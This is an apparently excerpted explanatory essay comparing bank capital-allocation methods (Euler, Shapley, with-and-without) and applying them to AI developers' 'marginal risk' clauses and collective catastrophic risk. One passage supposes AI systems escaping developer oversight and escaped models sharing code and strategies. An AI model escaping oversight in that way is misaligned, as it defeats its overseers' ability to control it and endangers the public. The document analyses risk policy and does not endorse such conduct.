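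The disagreement with Euler comes entirely from the square root in the standard deviation. If the bank used Shapley allocation to divide its variance instead, A would add its own variance plus twice its covariance with each line that had already joined. Each other line joins before A in half of the orders, so A's average contribution would be its own variance plus its covariance with each other line, or 13,000. B's would be 5,400 and C's 5,200, which are exactly the Euler proportions. With the square root, the same increase in variance raises the standard deviation more when the bank's existing variance is small. C adds 80 million to the standard deviation if it joins first but only 28.1 million if it joins after A alone, although the two are uncorrelated. Stand-alone size therefore matters more under Shapley allocation, which raises C's share relative to B's because C is larger.

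### The conditions behind the rule

Shapley derived his formula from four conditions. The shares add up to the total, units that add the same amount to every group get equal shares, and a riskless unit's share equals its stand-alone risk. The fourth condition, additivity, requires that when two games are added together, each unit's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

Additivity is hard to defend for a bank. Csóka and Pintér (2014), in *On the impossibility of fair risk allocation*, object that merging the portfolios of two games usually creates new diversification, so the merged risk is not the sum of the original risks. They rely instead on Peyton Young's 1985 theorem, which replaces the last two conditions with strong monotonicity. This requires that a unit's share not rise if its stand-alone risk and the risk it adds to every group stay the same or fall. Csóka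 and Pintér prove that, for coherent risk measures, Shapley allocation is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, full allocation and equal treatment.

The proportional rule fails this test. When the correlation between A and B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, C adds 12.3 million to the pair instead of 13.6 million, and its other contributions stay the same. C's proportional share still rises by 5 million, while its Shapley share falls from 40.4 to 40.0 million.

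Equal treatment also has a drawback. In Buch and Dorfleitner's example of a hedge and an investment, Shapley allocation gives both units a share of zero, so managers could not tell from the figures that expanding the hedge makes the firm safer.

Shapley allocation handles the two independent loans from earlier better than Euler allocation does. When one loan is 100 and the other 101, their Euler shares of the 95% ES are 23.2 and 80.8, while their Shapley shares are 51.6 and 52.4. A bank that wants nearly identical loans to carry nearly identical capital has a strong reason to prefer Shapley allocation, particularly if its total consists of a few rare, large losses.

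### Players who can join in part

In 1974 Shapley and the mathematician Robert Aumann extended the rule to players who can take part by degrees. Suppose the bank cuts every line into thousands of thin slices, which join in random order. When a tenth of the slices have joined, the bank will almost always contain close to a tenth of each line. A slice of A that arrives at that moment adds risk at the rate that applies to a bank one-tenth the size. Averaging the rate over all sizes gives the Aumann–Shapley value,

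$$K_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(\lambda, \dots, \lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $f$ is again total risk as a function of the lines' sizes and $\lambda$ is the fraction of each line that has joined.

If risk is homogeneous of degree 1, differentiating $f(tu) = t f(u)$ with respect to $u_i$ gives

$$t\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(tu) = t\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(u).$$

The rate is therefore the same at every scale, so its average equals the rate at full size, which is the Euler contribution. In the example bank, splitting each line in half and averaging over every order in which the six halves can join gives A, B and C Shapley shares of 78.9, 35.8 and 38.9 million. As the slices get finer, the shares move steadily closer to the Euler figures of 84.6, 35.2 and 33.8 million.

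The Aumann–Shapley value also adds up to the total for smooth measures that are not homogeneous. For variance, the Euler contributions add up to twice the total, and the integral halves them. But Aumann–Shapley shares can be unstable, as Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016) found for insurers in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*. An insurer that sells twice as many policies does not need twice the capital, because the extra claims are partly independent of the old ones. The Aumann–Shapley value can then assign part of the business more capital than it would need by itself. Their solution is to calculate Euler shares as if the insurer could hold any fraction of its current book of policies. They prove that with standard deviation or ES, these shares give no part of the business a reason to split off.

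### "No undercut"

Denault's "no undercut" condition rules out such overcharging. The example bank's Shapley shares meet it for every group of whole lines. A and B together carry 113.2 million, against the 140.0 million they would need as a stand-alone pair. A and C carry 117.2 million against 128.1 million, and B and C carry 76.8 million against 87.2 million. If the risk measure is sub-additive, no single line can fail the test, because a line never adds more than its stand-alone risk in any order of joining.

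Larger groups can fail it, as Csóka and Pintér show with an example of three divisions that uses the worst possible loss as the risk measure. In a version with risks written as positive numbers, each division could lose 100 million. Divisions 1 and 3 can suffer that loss in the same event, so together they need 200 million. Adding division 2 to either one doesn't increase the worst loss, so division 2 could form a firm with division 1, or with division 3, that needed only 100 million. All three together need 200 million.

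The Shapley shares are 83.3, 33.3 and 83.3. Divisions 1 and 2 are together allocated 116.7, but they would need only 100 as a separate firm. The only allocation that gives no group more than it would need as a separate firm is 100, 0 and 100, which is also the Euler allocation. Division 2's Shapley share is 33.3 because it joins first in a third of the orders and adds 100 in each of them, although it adds nothing when it joins after another division.

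Scaringi and Bianchetti present "no undercut" as a consequence of sub-additivity. This is correct for Euler shares, but the example shows that Shapley shares need a stronger condition. Shapley shares satisfy "no undercut" if no unit adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. Division 1 breaks this condition because it adds nothing to division 2 alone but adds 100 to divisions 2 and 3 together.

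Csóka and Pintér prove that no allocation rule for coherent risk measures can always satisfy "no undercut", equal treatment and strong monotonicity together. Shapley allocation can violate "no undercut", while Euler allocation satisfies it but can violate equal treatment.

Denault's stability condition is stricter than the test of whole units because, as Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) describe it, no division or set of divisions should gain by withdrawing fully or in part. When the risk measure is sub-additive, homogeneous and smooth at the bank's present size, only the Euler shares meet this condition. In the example bank, four-fifths of A plus all of B and C would carry 138.3 million of Shapley capital, but would need only 137.1 million as a separate bank. Whether this matters depends on the units. A trading desk cannot leave its bank, wholly or partly, though its managers can still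 complain that they are subsidising other desks.

### Scaringi and Bianchetti's tests

Scaringi and Bianchetti make the most detailed recent argument for Shapley allocation. They compare it with stand-alone figures, proportional shares, Euler shares, and with-and-without contributions rescaled to add up to the total. Their first test uses ten independent units with identical normal distributions, so each should receive a tenth of the risk. They estimate the shares from increasingly large samples, up to a million simulated outcomes. Shapley shares converged on a tenth quickly, second only to proportional shares. For VaR, the rescaled with-and-without contributions converged most slowly.

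Direct Euler allocation worked for standard deviation and ES, but for VaR it did not converge to the right answer, because a VaR estimate from a finite sample depends on individual outcomes. Three approximations came much closer, two based on correlations and one that averages over outcomes near the VaR.

A second test uses five equally risky units. One is a hedging unit, which has a correlation of −0.3 with each of the other four, and those four have correlations of 0.3 with one another. Proportional allocation gives the hedging unit 20% of the VaR. Shapley allocation cuts its share by 73.4%, to about 5.3%, while Euler allocation gives it about −3.2%.

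Scaringi and Bianchetti regard the hedging unit's negative share as a potential problem for Euler allocation, but the calculation behind its positive Shapley share makes that objection less convincing. If each unit has a standard deviation of 1, the hedging unit adds 1.00 to the risk when it joins first and 0.18 when it joins second. It reduces the risk by 0.06, 0.19 or 0.27 when it joins third, fourth or fifth. Its Shapley share is positive because the average includes orders in which it joins an empty or nearly empty bank, unlike the real one.

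For a more realistic test, they use a trading book with hundreds of thousands of instruments, arranged in 4 desks at the top level, 12 at the next and 24 at the lowest. They divide the sum of the 99% VaR and a stressed VaR, following Basel 2.5, the trading rules that came after the 2008 financial crisis. The stressed VaR applies market movements from a bad historical period to the present portfolio. Each figure uses 250 daily outcomes, so the two or three worst days determine it.

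At the top level, the desk with the largest stand-alone risk received the largest proportional share but a smaller Shapley share, because it hedged the other large desks in many possible groups. Its with-and-without contribution was negligible. The two Euler approximations differed sharply from the other rules, and Scaringi and Bianchetti acknowledge that neither came close to the theoretical Euler shares. The comparison therefore shows that Euler shares of a historical VaR are hard to estimate, but not how well true Euler shares would describe the desks.

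They also test one part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the newer Basel rules, which they say replace Basel 2.5 from January 2027. That part covers share prices and combines the desks' sensitivities to them using weights and correlations set by the regulation. Shapley allocation gave the dominant portfolios less capital than proportional allocation did, and spread the difference among the rest. The only negative share was −0.1%. The test compares Shapley only with proportional allocation, although the Euler rule would have been easier to apply here because Schulze (2018) had already worked out Euler shares for the new charges.

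### The cost of trying every order

The main practical objection to Shapley allocation is the amount of computing it needs. A simple program needs 32 risk calculations for 4 desks, 24,576 for 12 desks and more than 201 million for 24. Storing each group's risk for reuse would cut the last figure to about 16.8 million, but each extra desk would still double the number. Scaringi and Bianchetti took 72 seconds on a laptop processor to divide a VaR based on 100,000 simulated outcomes among 10 units, and estimated that 27 units would take 294 days.

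A Monte Carlo program can estimate the Shapley shares by sampling the orders instead of trying them all. It picks an order at random, adds the units one by one, records how much each adds, and repeats. Each unit's average addition approaches its exact Shapley share as the number of orders grows, and quadrupling that number halves the typical error. Scaringi and Bianchetti also pair each order with its reverse, so that a unit that joins early in one joins late in the other. In every order, the units' additions sum to the total, so the estimated shares do too, however few orders the program has tried.

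With sampling, computing time rises only in proportion to the number of units. Sampling became faster than the exact method somewhere between 10 and 14 units, and with 5,000 pairs of orders, the errors for the 24 desks were too small to see on a chart. Computing time is therefore a weak reason for a bank to reject Shapley allocation, if it can quickly recalculate the risk of a group of units.

This was not possible for one part of the Basel 2.5 charge, which covers defaults and downgrades of bond issuers and needs its own slow simulation. Scaringi and Bianchetti leave it out of their tests and suggest that banks divide it in proportion to stand-alone risk. A bank that did so would divide the charge for some of its rarest and largest losses using the rule that ignores dependence.

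### Negative shares and nested desks

Shapley shares can be negative too, when a unit hedges most of the others or is so small that its additions are close to zero. A negative share means the unit makes the bank safer, but many banks want capital charges that are zero or more. Scaringi and Bianchetti offer two adjustments that keep the total unchanged: setting negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest, or removing the minus signs and rescaling every share.

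If three desks have shares of 70, 50 and −20 million, the first adjustment gives 58.3, 41.7 and 0 million, and the second gives 50.0, 35.7 and 14.3 million. The second seems hard to justify because it charges the third desk for reducing the bank's risk, and would charge it more for a better hedge. The first sets the third desk's share to zero, which removes its reward but at least does not penalise it.

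Large banks also need figures for each division and for the desks within it, and Shapley shares calculated separately at each level do not match. If B and C form one division, and A is the only other unit at the top level, the division's share is 70.4 million, but the shares of B and C at the lower level add up to 76.8 million.

Scaringi and Bianchetti describe three ways to reconcile the levels. The bank can scale the desks' shares down to fit the division's, which gives B 33.4 million and C 37.0 million. It can discard the division's 70.4 million and use the sum of the desks' shares. Or it can run a separate allocation inside each division, which takes less computation but leaves out hedges between desks in different divisions. The choice depends partly on what managers want the figures for.

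They conclude that Shapley allocation offers the best compromise. Its allocations add up exactly to the total under any risk measure, it accounts for interactions among all the units, and sampling makes it practical to compute. The argument is strongest for banks that still use a historical VaR. It is weaker for ES, the measure to which the Basel rules are moving internal models, because Euler allocation also passed the numerical tests for ES and needs far fewer calculations.

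### Grouping and small changes

The mismatch between levels arises from a deeper problem, which is that a Shapley share depends on how the bank groups its units. When B and C merge into one division, A's share rises from 76.8 to 83.2 million, although no one has bought or sold anything. In the example bank, whichever two lines merge, their combined share falls by 6.4 million and the third line's share rises by the same amount. Two managers could therefore lower their combined capital by redrawing the organisation chart. A's Euler share is 84.6 million however the units are grouped, and the Euler shares of B and C always add up to that of their division.

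Kalkbrener's derivation of the Euler rule assumes from the start that a division's share does not depend on how the rest of the firm is divided. Csóka and Pintér call this "a strange and strong assumption". It seems reasonable for a bank, because its internal boundaries are largely a matter of administrative convenience. It is less compelling when the units make their own decisions and could act alone. For AI, the players might be companies, models or individual releases, and a company's Shapley share of the same total could depend on which is chosen.

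Shapley shares are also an unreliable guide to small changes in exposure. Tasche proved that only Euler allocation always gives the right signal, so Shapley shares can mislead when they differ from Euler contributions. Suppose C expects to earn 9.0 million euros instead of the 10.5 million assumed earlier. The bank's return on its ES capital is then 9.58%. C's Shapley capital is 94.5 million, so its return appears to be 9.5%, slightly below the bank's, and head office might decide to limit its growth. But expanding C by 10% would raise the bank's return to 9.61%. C's return on its Euler capital is 11.4%, which correctly indicates that a small expansion would help.

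Shapley allocation also doesn't protect managers from one another's decisions. If C halves its business, B's share rises from 36.4 to 41.8 million under Shapley allocation and from 35.2 to 42.4 million under Euler allocation. *An impossibility theorem on capital allocation* (Guan, Tsanakas and Wang, 2021) shows that some of this dependence is unavoidable. It proves an impossibility result for two requirements: that the total capital depend only on the risk of the combined portfolio, and that shrinking one line leave another line's capital unchanged.

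A Shapley share is equally unsuitable for deciding whether to close a line. C's share is 40.4 million, but closing C would reduce the bank's total by only 13.6 million.

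## The case for counting only what removing a source would save: bank units and AI companies' "marginal risk"

The finance professors Robert Merton and André Perold would also charge C 13.6 million euros, the amount the bank would save by closing it. In *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms* (1993), they argued that a firm deciding whether to keep a business should count only the capital it would no longer need without that business. Added up across all the businesses, these amounts usually come to less than the firm's total capital. Merton and Perold would leave the rest unallocated, because allocating all the capital can make a worthwhile business look unprofitable.

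Several AI companies apply a similar test to catastrophic risk. Their safety policies let them consider how much their own models would add to a danger that rivals' models already pose.

### What closing a line would save

A line's with-and-without contribution is the bank's risk minus the risk of the same bank without that line:

$$W_i = \rho(L) - \rho(L - L_i)$$

Closing A leaves the example bank with B and C and lowers its standard deviation from 153.6 million to 87.2 million, a saving of 66.4 million. The same subtraction gives 25.6 million for B and 13.6 million for C. These are also the amounts each line adds when it joins last.

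| Line | Euler share (millions) | Shapley share | With-and-without contribution | With-and-without, rescaled to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.6 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 96.6 |
| B | 35.2 | 36.4 | 25.6 | 37.2 |
| C | 33.8 | 40.4 | 13.6 | 19.8 |
| Sum | 153.6 | 153.6 | 105.6 | 153.6 |

The three contributions sum to 105.6 million, which leaves 48.0 million, or 31% of the total, unallocated. This happens because each figure assumes that the other two lines stay open. If B closes first, C no longer offsets any of B's losses, so closing C saves 28.1 million instead of 13.6 million. Closing B and C together saves 53.6 million, while their separate contributions add up to 39.2 million.

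### Why the Euler share is never smaller

In the example bank, every with-and-without contribution is below the Euler share. Tasche shows that it can never be above it if the risk measure is smooth, sub-additive and homogeneous of degree 1. To see why, let the bank shrink line $i$ by a small fraction $h$. The smaller bank is a mixture of the present bank and the bank without the line:

$$L - hL_i = (1-h)\,L + h\,(L - L_i).$$

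Sub-additivity and homogeneity together mean that the risk of a mixture is at most the same mixture of the two risks. So

$$\rho(L) - \rho(L - hL_i) \ge h\,[\rho(L) - \rho(L - L_i)].$$

Shrinking a line by 1% therefore saves at least 1% of what closing it would save. Dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ approach zero turns the left side into the Euler contribution, which is therefore at least as large as the with-and-without contribution. Euler contributions add up to the total, so with-and-without contributions cannot add up to more than that.

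The with-and-without contribution averages the rate at which C increases the total as C grows from nothing to its present size, while the Euler share uses only the rate at the present size, where it is highest. With only A and B, the bank has a standard deviation of 140.0 million. Adding C at a fifth of its present size would lower this to 139.2 million, because at that size C mostly offsets B's losses. With half of C it would be 141.4 million, and with all of C it is 153.6 million.

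The result fails without sub-additivity. The two independent loans from earlier have a combined 95% VaR of 100, but either loan alone has a VaR of zero. Removing either one saves 100, so the two contributions sum to 200, twice the total. The pair's ES is 103.2 and a single loan's is 80, so under ES each loan contributes 23.2 and 55% of the total is unassigned. A with-and-without calculation can leave most of a risk unassigned when the risk comes from a few rare, large losses.

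### Closing a line, shrinking it and setting its targets

Suppose that C's expected profit falls from 10.5 to 5.0 million euros a year and that the bank's shareholders want a 10% return on their capital. C's Euler capital, measured in ES, is 79.1 million, so its return is 6.3%, and head office might decide to close it. But closing C would free only 31.8 million of capital, which is Merton and Perold's figure and the right one to use for this decision. At 10%, that capital is worth 3.2 million a year, less than the 5.0 million in profit the bank would lose.

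The Euler figure gives the right answer for a smaller change. Halving C would free 28.5 million of capital, worth about 2.9 million a year, at a cost of 2.5 million in profit. The bank should shrink C but keep it open.

With-and-without figures work badly as the basis for every line's profit target. To earn 10% on these figures, A would need a profit of 15.5 million, B 6.0 million and C 3.2 million, or 24.7 million in all. The bank needs 35.9 million to earn 10% on its full capital, so every manager could meet the target while the bank returned only 6.9%.

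Some banks close the gap by multiplying every contribution by the same factor, as in the last column of the table. Tasche points out that the rescaled figures generally lose RORAC compatibility, so they can mislead a bank about which lines to expand. With a profit of 5.0 million, C would earn 10.8% on its rescaled capital, compared with 8.5% for the bank, yet expanding C by 10% would reduce the bank's return to 8.4%. Rescaling also removes the method's main attraction, because the figures no longer equal the amounts that closing each line would save.

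### The comparison in AI companies' policies

Bankers often call the difference between the total with a unit and the total without it the unit's "marginal" contribution. AI companies use "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds relative to a baseline, so its size depends heavily on the baseline they choose. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

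The comparison with competitors is the one that resembles a bank working out what closing a business line would save. The company asks how much its own decision would change the total risk, given that its rivals' models are already available. The decision may be to release a model at all, or only to release it with weaker safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to this comparison, explicitly or by implication.

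OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information that supports this.

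*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer training practices as work in progress.

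Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of some protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company dropped that condition in September 2025 but kept a narrower version for security against model theft. It may adjust the level of security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Treating theft separately makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

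Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this test can clear every model at once. If two models could each help an attacker to the same extent, the scenario could still occur if either one were removed, so neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Microsoft and Amazon use a looser comparison with other available tools, which may include rivals' models.

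### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the most detailed rules. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it added a broader clause. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would add little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

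Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The original version, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals do not. The change may be smaller than it looks because, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

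Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic must still assess the absolute risk from each threat. It also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Its August risk report covered both marginal and absolute risk, and the commentator Mowshowitz welcomed this in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

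If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high but justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must also explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

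Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation.

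| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
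| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments leave a large gap, because neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a developer whose safeguards are poor or unknown. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this does not commit it to doing so.

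The gap has mattered more since November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. If a highly capable model is close, the company's duty to delay could soon depend on what it knows about its rivals. On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). More rules may follow, since *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a planned policy on the speed of research.

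### Why the companies compare themselves with rivals

Anthropic presents its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, and no single company controls it. If one careful developer paused development to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models and to influence policy. The world could then be more dangerous than if that developer had continued. Anthropic said in July that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

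Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in its framework, that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Cost probably matters too. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage, although safeguards take time and money. They also give commercial reasons for keeping strong safeguards, including customers' trust and readiness for future regulation.

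Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without it. That would be a negative with-and-without contribution, like that of a bank desk that hedges the others. The proposed mechanism is a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

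Both arguments depend on predicting what rivals would do. A bank can usually assume that A and B will keep their present business when it closes C. But a developer's withdrawal could slow its competitors by easing the race, or its customers and staff could move to them. Anthropic's definition includes the word "unavoidably", which presupposes that Anthropic's decision cannot change the risk from other developers.

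### What a company would have to know

Before a company relaxes a safeguard on these grounds, it has to establish that a rival's model has passed a dangerous threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably, and found no explanation in the frameworks of how companies would try.

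Companies have trouble judging even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections before it had worked out whether the model needed them. The research group METR later reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the automated-research threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. A competitor relying on published test results is unlikely to settle a question that outside experts could not settle with confidential data.

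Safeguards are even less visible from outside. A company may keep some of them secret, and testers who see only a model's answers cannot tell which safeguards shaped those answers. Two developers can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. The company making the comparison has a commercial interest in finding its rival more dangerous and less careful than the rival really is, so any errors are likely to favour the company.

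Suppose that a company nevertheless gets both judgements right. Whether total risk stays level then depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions:

- Attackers must know about the rival's less protected model. They may instead try a better-known product, and would then benefit if its maker relaxed its safeguards.
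- They must be able to switch to the rival's model easily. A model that they have to download and run on their own computers may be much harder to use than a familiar chatbot.
- They must gain nothing by using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last one unlikely to hold, since different models have different strengths. If it fails and an attack needs help from both models, withdrawing either one prevents the attack. Each model's with-and-without contribution then equals the entire risk, and the two contributions add up to twice the total, as they did for the VaR of the two loans.

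Harm from accidents depends more on how many people are exposed. If one company's chatbot lacks a safeguard and sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, its 50 million users are at risk. If another company with 200 million users then drops the same safeguard, the number at risk rises to 250 million. The first chatbot does not protect the second company's users, so the companies' argument is weak for this kind of harm.

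The argument also looks weak for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's oversight. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could roughly double the chance, unless the two share the same flaw. Several escaped models might also exchange code and strategies, or make one another's behaviour worse. The argument is most convincing for theft and some kinds of misuse, where one freely available model can give an attacker nearly everything that a second would.

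### When several sources are each dispensable

A with-and-without comparison works especially badly when harm has more causes than it needs. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, so every with-and-without contribution is zero, even though the mines together caused the illness. Shapley allocation would give each mine a fifth of the responsibility. Courts in some countries would hold every owner liable, and Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a risk and then weakened their protections against it.

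Other dangerous industries rarely accept the excuse. An airline would struggle to persuade its regulator that it could spend less on safety because a competitor had more crashes. European transport regulation does use a comparison, but as a minimum standard of safety, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The nearest parallel to the AI companies' clauses comes from biology, where a laboratory may find it easier to justify work on a virus that other laboratories already hold. Williams and colleagues point out that biological research faces much stricter regulation than AI.

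### Risk creep

The total can rise even when each comparison is accurate, because each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, warned in June 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices.

For example, five developers might each follow a rule that no release may add more than half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If each releases four models a year, the total could rise by up to 10 points in a year without anyone breaking the rule. A developer whose next model would add 3 points could also add the same amount through six smaller releases. A limit on each developer's yearly increase would prevent this splitting, but the increases from different developers would still add up.

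Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrast it with a sudden race to the bottom, in which one careless company gives all the others a reason to lower their safeguards together. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to should slow such a race but would not stop it, because each company could stay slightly more protective than the next while the whole group still lowered its safeguards whenever the least careful company lowered its own.

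A fixed baseline avoids drift. Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise need to recruit, and a footnote suggests judging this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With this baseline, competitors' releases of dangerous models since 2023 do not lower a model's measured risk. But a comparison with 2023 cannot show how much one company would reduce risk by holding back now.

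### Three developers and one catastrophe

Critics of marginal risk have also argued that the clauses can excuse very little. Since there are only three to ten leading developers, depending on the count, each one's contribution should be at least about a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

A contribution can be much smaller than that. In one counterexample, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making its system safe by the time it is built. All three are equally likely to finish first, and the first system decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent later dangerous ones.

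The chance that at least one developer succeeds is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the first system is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of doom. With two developers, the same calculation gives 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
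| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

Each of the three developers therefore has a with-and-without contribution of 2.88 points, about one thirty-first of the total. The three contributions sum to 8.64 points, and the other 80.64 are not assigned to any developer. Shapley allocation would give each developer 29.76 points, the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88.

The critics' rule of thumb works better when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, the total would be 2.67% and each contribution 0.88 points, about a third of the total. Small independent risks seldom coincide, so removing one developer removes nearly all the risk it brought. The clauses therefore excuse a developer most, relative to the total risk, when a catastrophe is already likely. Even then, a developer's contribution of 2.88 points is an enormous risk to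 impose, amounting to about 230 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive.

People who work at AI companies may reply that they never relied on this kind of argument, because they expect their company to improve the odds. In the example, the third developer's presence would reduce the chance of doom if it had more than about a 19% chance of making its system safe. With a 30% chance, the chance of doom would fall from 86.4% to 82.7%. A company could therefore lower the total risk even though its own system, if it came first, would probably kill everyone.

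That conclusion is fragile because it assumes that the other two would build just as fast without the third. Suppose each would have had only a 50% chance of success if the third company had not intensified the race. The chance of doom without it would then have been 67.5%, and the careful company's entry would have raised it by 15 points. Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on the same uncertainty, which a calculation that holds rivals' behaviour fixed cannot resolve.

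The example also suggests that the developers lack trust more than they have conflicting interests. A developer that withdraws while the other two carry on reduces everyone's risk by only 2.88 points and gives up whatever it hoped to gain. But if the other two have stopped, going ahead alone creates a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, which few people would accept for any reward. Each developer might therefore prefer to stop if it were confident that the others would too.

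Conditional promises such as those in Appendix A could help build that confidence, but only if companies can verify one another's safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes to slow development through collective action among the leading companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. The with-and-without figures greatly understate what such an agreement could achieve. In the example, a developer that stops alone removes 2.88 points of risk, while an agreement that stops all three removes the full 89.28.

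## The case for applying bank risk methods to AI

AI developers who agreed to limit their combined risk would still have to decide how much risk to accept in total and how much of it each company could create. Banks routinely make both decisions. The board sets a limit for the whole bank, head office divides it among the divisions, and each division splits its share among its desks. Several recent proposals would budget AI risk in a similar way.

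The case for applying bank risk methods to AI is strong. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent a gradual build-up, because even a release that added little risk would use up part of the limit. If the shares added up to the total, someone would be responsible for every part of it, whereas with-and-without contributions can leave most of it unassigned. A charge for correlation would give developers a reason not to copy one another's training methods and safeguards. A price on each contribution would also direct effort to where it reduces the total most. If the example bank shrank line A by a tenth, its total risk would fall by 8.4 million euros. Shrinking line C by a tenth would reduce it by 3.2 million, although C's stand-alone risk is only a fifth smaller than A's.

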